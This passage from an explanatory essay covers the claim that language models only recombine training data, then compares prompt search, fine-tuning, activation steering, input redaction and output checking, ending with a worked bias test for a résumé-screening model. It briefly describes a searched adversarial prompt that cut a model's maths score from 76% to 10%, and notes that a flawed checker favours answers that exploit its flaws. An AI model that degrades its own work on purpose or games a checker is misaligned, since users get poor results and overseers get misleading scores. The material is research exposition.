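These tests offer plenty of support for the view that language models only recombine their training data. GPT-4 could shift letters by 1 and by 3 but not by 2, a problem that someone who understood the method could hardly have. The most direct evidence comes from Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. The models learned to transform strings of letters, by shifting each letter along the alphabet or moving letters to new positions, and to write out the steps. They did this almost perfectly for combinations of operations like those in training but failed almost completely on unfamiliar ones, often after writing steps that looked sensible. A little extra training on the new combinations fixed the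 problem. The paper concludes that step-by-step reasoning is a "mirage" that disappears outside the training distribution.

The experiment shows that fluent reasoning doesn't prove a model has learned a general method, but it is much weaker evidence about large models. The small models had seen only a few kinds of letter puzzle, so a narrow trick was enough to do well in training. Alam found something similar when training models on the board games. Training on one rule improved results on that rule but worsened them on the opposite one, while training on both generalised more broadly. How far a model generalises seems to depend on how varied its training data is, and large models train on very varied data. The near-equal scores of o1-preview on common and rare tasks also fit this explanation better than a fixed limit.

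A general limit on novelty would show up in tasks whose answers were nowhere in the training data, such as mathematical problems that were still open in 2026. One of these concerned 3-SAT, the puzzle Yu and colleagues used in their proof about finding the best prompt. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that any method of solving 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model, with no human input, had found the core of a faster method that refutes the hypothesis.

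The refutation is almost an altered-task test, because the model had to produce something that its training text made look unlikely. Nobody had published such a method, so the model couldn't have copied it. And because so much work in computer science assumed the hypothesis, the familiar answer was that no such method exists.

It wasn't an isolated case. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, only a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, which can be found by searching through enough cases, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

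The claim that models "only" recombine is false if it means they can't correctly answer questions nobody had answered. A new proof can fairly be called recombination, since it combines known definitions and techniques, and mathematicians had written about these problems at length, so the models had plenty of material to combine. But human mathematicians also build proofs from earlier work, and if recombination includes refuting a hypothesis that a whole field relied on, saying that models "only" recombine doesn't rule anything out.

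The weaker of the two readings of "pattern-matching" therefore still holds, since frequencies in the training data influence what a model says. That influence is strong enough that Claude Sonnet 5 missed more than half of the altered counts in the same year that an internal Claude model found the core of the 3-SAT refutation. The theorems don't show that every model can do new things, or that a prompt alone can make one do them, since the laboratories' strongest models have had a great deal of further training. But they do mean that when a model gives the familiar answer to an unfamiliar question, calling it a pattern-matcher is no reason to stop looking for a better prompt. It is more useful to find out what in the request triggers the familiar answer, and whether the detail that should change that answer is reaching the model at all.

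## Deciding when to change something other than the prompt

A detail that never reaches the model can't affect its answer, however clearly the prompt mentions it, so the input has to change. Other failures need other remedies, and a few tests usually show which to try first. The table assumes the tester has run the request in several wordings, with and without examples, and has read enough raw answers to rule out a scoring error.

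| What the tests show | First remedy | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent wordings get different answers | Fix the answer format | Combine the answers from several wordings |
| Examples help and instructions don't | Add examples that rule out the unwanted behaviour | Fine-tune on a larger set of examples |
| Both help, but not enough | Let software search for a better prompt | Fine-tune |
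| The same pattern survives every prompt | Hide the cue that triggers it | Change the weights or internal activity, or check the outputs |
| The model misses a detail it needs | Supply the detail in another form, such as text instead of a picture | Give that step to other software |

Averaging scores across several prompt wordings reduces the errors that differ between wordings, but not a bias they all share. If wording shifts a score with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the shifts are independent, averaging five wordings cuts that to 8/√5, or about 3.6 points, but requires five times as many model calls.

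Nobody can try every prompt, so a pattern counts as surviving prompting once it has persisted across changes of instructions, examples, roles and vocabulary. Changing the model's weights may still work then, as it did for the mixture of coins that no prompt could make the model match.

### Letting software search for the prompt

Automatic prompt search tests and revises prompts as a patient person would by hand. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a plain prompt and runs it on a few tasks. A language model then uses the transcripts, scores and error messages to diagnose what went wrong and rewrite the instructions. If the new version does better on the same tasks, it joins a pool of candidates. The search chooses which prompt to revise next from all the candidates that do best on at least one validation task, because a search that revises only the best prompt overall tends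 to get stuck.

They compared this on Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, which changes the weights. Reinforcement learning used 24,000 attempts per task, and the search was allowed between 1,839 and 7,051.

| Task | Starting prompt | Reinforcement learning | Prompt search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
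| Protecting private details | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Mathematics (LiveBench) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

The largest gain came on a task where the starting prompt left out most of what the model needed to know. It asked the model to write a search query based on a question and a summary of the first document found. The prompt search produced a version explaining that the query should look for whatever the first document lacked. For example, if that document gave the population of a parish and the question was about the whole region, the query should name the region. Training did better on AIME, where the difficulty lies in the mathematics. The 6-point difference is only about two of the test's 30 problems, but it fits the idea that prompt search mainly fills gaps in the instructions.

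Prompts found this way can also work on other models. Prompts written for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 53.0 to 62.0, while prompts written for GPT-4.1 mini itself raised it to 65.2. The odd texts in Batorski and colleagues' study transferred much less well, perhaps because they contained no explanation of the task.

A prompt search can also reduce a model's score. A variant of the method that merges candidates lowered Qwen3-8B's score on following instructions from 36.9 to 28.2. When Agrawal and colleagues searched for a harmful prompt, they found one that added trivia about honey and dolphins and cut GPT-5 mini's AIME score from 76% to 10%. With this prompt, the model ended most answers with the literal placeholder "<final answer>".

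### Prompting against fine-tuning and steering

Fine-tuning and activation steering act on the model directly, so it would be natural to expect them to control it better than words do. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested this on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary requests. A judge model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 gets

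3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5,

and an answer with a zero on any of them gets 0.

Prompting averaged 0.894. Three kinds of fine-tuning scored 0.741, 0.676 and 0.615, and the best steering method scored 0.543. The simplest kind of steering vector, the difference between the model's average activity with and without the concept, scored 0.239. Prompting's lead over the best fine-tuning method came from the larger model, where it scored 1.07 compared with 0.77. On the smaller model, both scored about 0.71.

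Steering with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features, scored 0.165 at best, but the method may be capable of more. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to choose the features, which brought the scores close to those of LoRA, the weakest of the three fine-tuning methods. That would still be well below prompting.

But a prompt can easily make a model mention a bridge. *AxBench* shows that prompting is hard to beat where it works, which is only weak evidence about whether other methods could change a stereotype or habit that prompts have failed to shift.

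*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with 23 methods and also measured what else changed. The table shows some of the results for the smaller Gemma model. All figures are changes on a scale from 0 to 2, and the other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Loss of fluency, English |
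|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Steering that imitates prompts | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Simple steering vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 |

Fine-tuning put more of the concept into the answers than prompting did, but made them less relevant to the request. The figures for full fine-tuning cover only 13 concepts, versus 50 for the other methods. Testing a remedy only in English could also miss much of the damage, since the simple steering vector reduced relevance more than twice as much in the other languages as in English.

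*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) achieves the largest gain by training a steering method to reproduce a prompt's effect on the model's internal activity. This method beats prompting if only the concept matters. Across eleven equally weighted measures of language, ability and safety, no steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also causing more side effects. Unlike a prompt, steering has an adjustable strength, so it can push a behaviour further when someone is willing to accept the side effects.

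### When steering vectors fail

A steering vector is an average, so it may represent the individual examples poorly. To make one, a researcher records the model's internal activity with an answer that shows the behaviour and with one that doesn't, subtracts the second from the first, and averages the differences over many questions. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, did this for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B. Steering worked more reliably when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector. For behaviours without these properties, the vector more often pushed individual answers the wrong way.

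Both checks use only the examples that produced the vector, so a developer can run them before steering the model. For most behaviours, about 150 examples gave nearly the same vector as 500. If the differences point in many directions, collecting more examples probably won't help.

A steering vector can also work on some prompts and fail on others. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the model's activations pointed away from the steering direction in 30% to 90% of failed prompts, depending on the kind of task. This was the most common type of failure, and the paper interprets it as a sign that the model didn't represent the concept for those prompts.

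Even a steering vector that works may damage other abilities. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal. For each case, Raj chose the steering strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three standard tests within a limit, then checked that choice on new questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 24 of 56 cases allowed any steering, and 9 of those 24 passed the check on new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 passed. Some failures at 1 point may be due to small samples, because a case passed only if its whole confidence interval stayed within the limit.

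Accuracy on grade-school maths, which the three tests didn't include, fell by 10 points on average at the 3-point setting, although with only 64 questions few of the individual drops were clear. In written answers, steering towards and away from flattery worked as intended, but steering either towards or away from made-up facts slightly increased them.

Steering one behaviour can shift others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured this for 67 behaviours in three models and found that the effects were widespread and often lopsided. For example, steering A could strengthen B while steering B weakened A. The paper also proposes a way to forecast these effects, which a developer could at least use to decide what to test first.

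Errors of judgement are an obvious target for steering because warnings do little against some of them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CogBias* that a debiasing prompt greatly reduced a model's preference for whichever option came first, but slightly worsened judgement errors such as anchoring. Steering cut the share of biased answers by 26% to 32% across four families of bias. After steering, Llama-3.3-70B lost less than 1 point on average over 25 other tests, but Qwen2.5-72B lost 19 points when steered against judgement errors.

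However, random directions reduced the biases almost as much, and the learned ones did only 1.6% better. Much of the improvement may therefore come from any disturbance to the model, which could disrupt a biased answer without producing a sound one. In Raj's experiments, by contrast, random directions of the same size had almost no effect on the behaviours. A test of any steering vector should include a comparison with random directions of the same size.

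### Changing the input or the output

The best way to keep a cue from influencing a model is to leave it out of the input. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation*, GPT-4.1 made yes-or-no decisions about people with and without being told their race and gender. Including those details moved its answers by an average of 3.85 units of log-odds. Instructions to set the details aside reduced the average differences between groups, but moved individual decisions further from those made without the details. The average distance was 4.64 when the prompt told the model to ignore them and 9.24 when it asked what the model would have decided without knowing them.

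Putting a redacted copy of the case in the same conversation didn't solve this either (7.25), because the original was still part of the prompt. The redacted text has to go into a new conversation. Leaving the redaction to the model is also risky. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 sent a request to a fresh copy of itself in only 24% of cases, and a third of those requests still contained "he" or "she".

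Software can generate several answers and keep the one that a checker scores highest. If 20% of answers are acceptable and the checker can recognise them, the chance that ten attempts include at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If only 0.1% are acceptable, the chance falls to about 1%. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar scores to adjust a steering vector for each request, with a penalty for distorting the model's normal probabilities. This method usually found higher-scoring answers, but it needs as many attempts as picking the best of several answers, plus access to the model's internals. With either method, a flawed checker will favour answers that exploit its flaws.

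| Remedy | Access needed | Main cost | Most reliable for | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt search | The prompt and a way to score answers | Hundreds or thousands of runs | Tasks with missing instructions | Performance on cases outside the search |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a provider's tuning service | Examples, training and retesting | Behaviour that examples show consistently | Relevance, other languages, other tasks |
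| Activation steering | The model's internals while it runs | Examples, and a search for layer and strength | Behaviour with a consistent internal direction | Maths, fluency, other behaviours |
| Hiding the cue | Control of the input | Redaction software | Cues the answer doesn't need | Answers that depended on the hidden detail |
| Checking outputs | Control of the output | Several answers per request | Faults visible in a single answer | Speed, and quality if the checker is flawed |

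### A model that screens job applications

Suppose an employer wants a model to decide which applicants get an interview. It should first set the largest gap in interview rates between two groups that it would accept, before any result can influence the choice. Say the limit is 2 percentage points and about half of all applicants get an interview. The number of applications needed from each group is

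n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / gap² = 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.02² = 9,800.

Here *p* is the interview rate, 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point gap.

The term 2p(1 − p) is the chance that two unrelated decisions differ. Much of that variation comes from differences in the applicants' qualifications. Matched pairs remove this source of variation by putting two names on the same résumé. If changing the name changes the decision in 10% of pairs, 0.1 replaces 0.5 in the formula and the test needs 1,960 pairs.

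To show that the gap is acceptable, the whole 95% confidence interval should lie within 2 points of zero; failing to detect a gap isn't enough. With 1,960 pairs, the interval extends 1.4 points either way, so even a model with no gap would pass only about 60% of the time, compared with about 95% for 4,000 pairs. The pairs should come from different résumés as far as possible, because ten versions of one résumé provide much less information than ten different résumés.

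The limit also has to suit the interview rate. If only 10% of applicants get an interview, a 2-point gap could mean 11% for one group and 9% for the other, making the second group's chance almost a fifth lower. A 1-point limit would make more sense at that rate.

The test prompt should contain everything the real one will, including the company description and any cap on the number of interviews, because in the hiring study such details produced gaps that didn't appear with simpler prompts. The employer then tries several wordings. The invented results below are gaps in percentage points, and a positive number means the model favoured group A.

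| Prompt | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| With a reminder about discrimination law | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| With the job criteria first | −3.9 | 6.6 |
| With a scoring form | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| With worked examples | −1.2 | 5.8 |

The size and direction of the first model's gap depend on the prompt's wording. The employer could choose one format, or use the majority answer from the five prompts, and then retest on new résumés. The second model favours group A under every prompt, so a majority vote would probably favour it too. Removing names and pronouns before the model receives the résumé is the better remedy in that case.

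Swapping names can't test the redacted version, because redaction makes the two résumés in each pair identical. The new pairs should differ in a hint that redaction leaves in place, such as a college affiliation.

If the gap is still too large with that hint, the employer could replace the college's name with the degree and subject, though this loses some relevant information. With an open model, it could instead edit the model's internal directions for race and gender. In tests by Karvonen and Marks, that edit changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points in settings without a bias to correct. A cruder version that erased the directions left some models unable to give a valid answer. With a closed model, the employer could have the model only extract qualifications into a form and leave the decision to a person or a fixed rule, which would need its own test for bias.

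Whatever the remedy, the employer has to check that the model still chooses well, because a model that rejects everyone has no gap. The test should include résumés that experienced recruiters agree are strong or weak. If the model also summarises interviews or writes to applicants, the employer should test those tasks too, because fine-tuning or steering could make it worse at them. The employer should repeat the tests whenever the provider updates the model or someone rewrites the company description.
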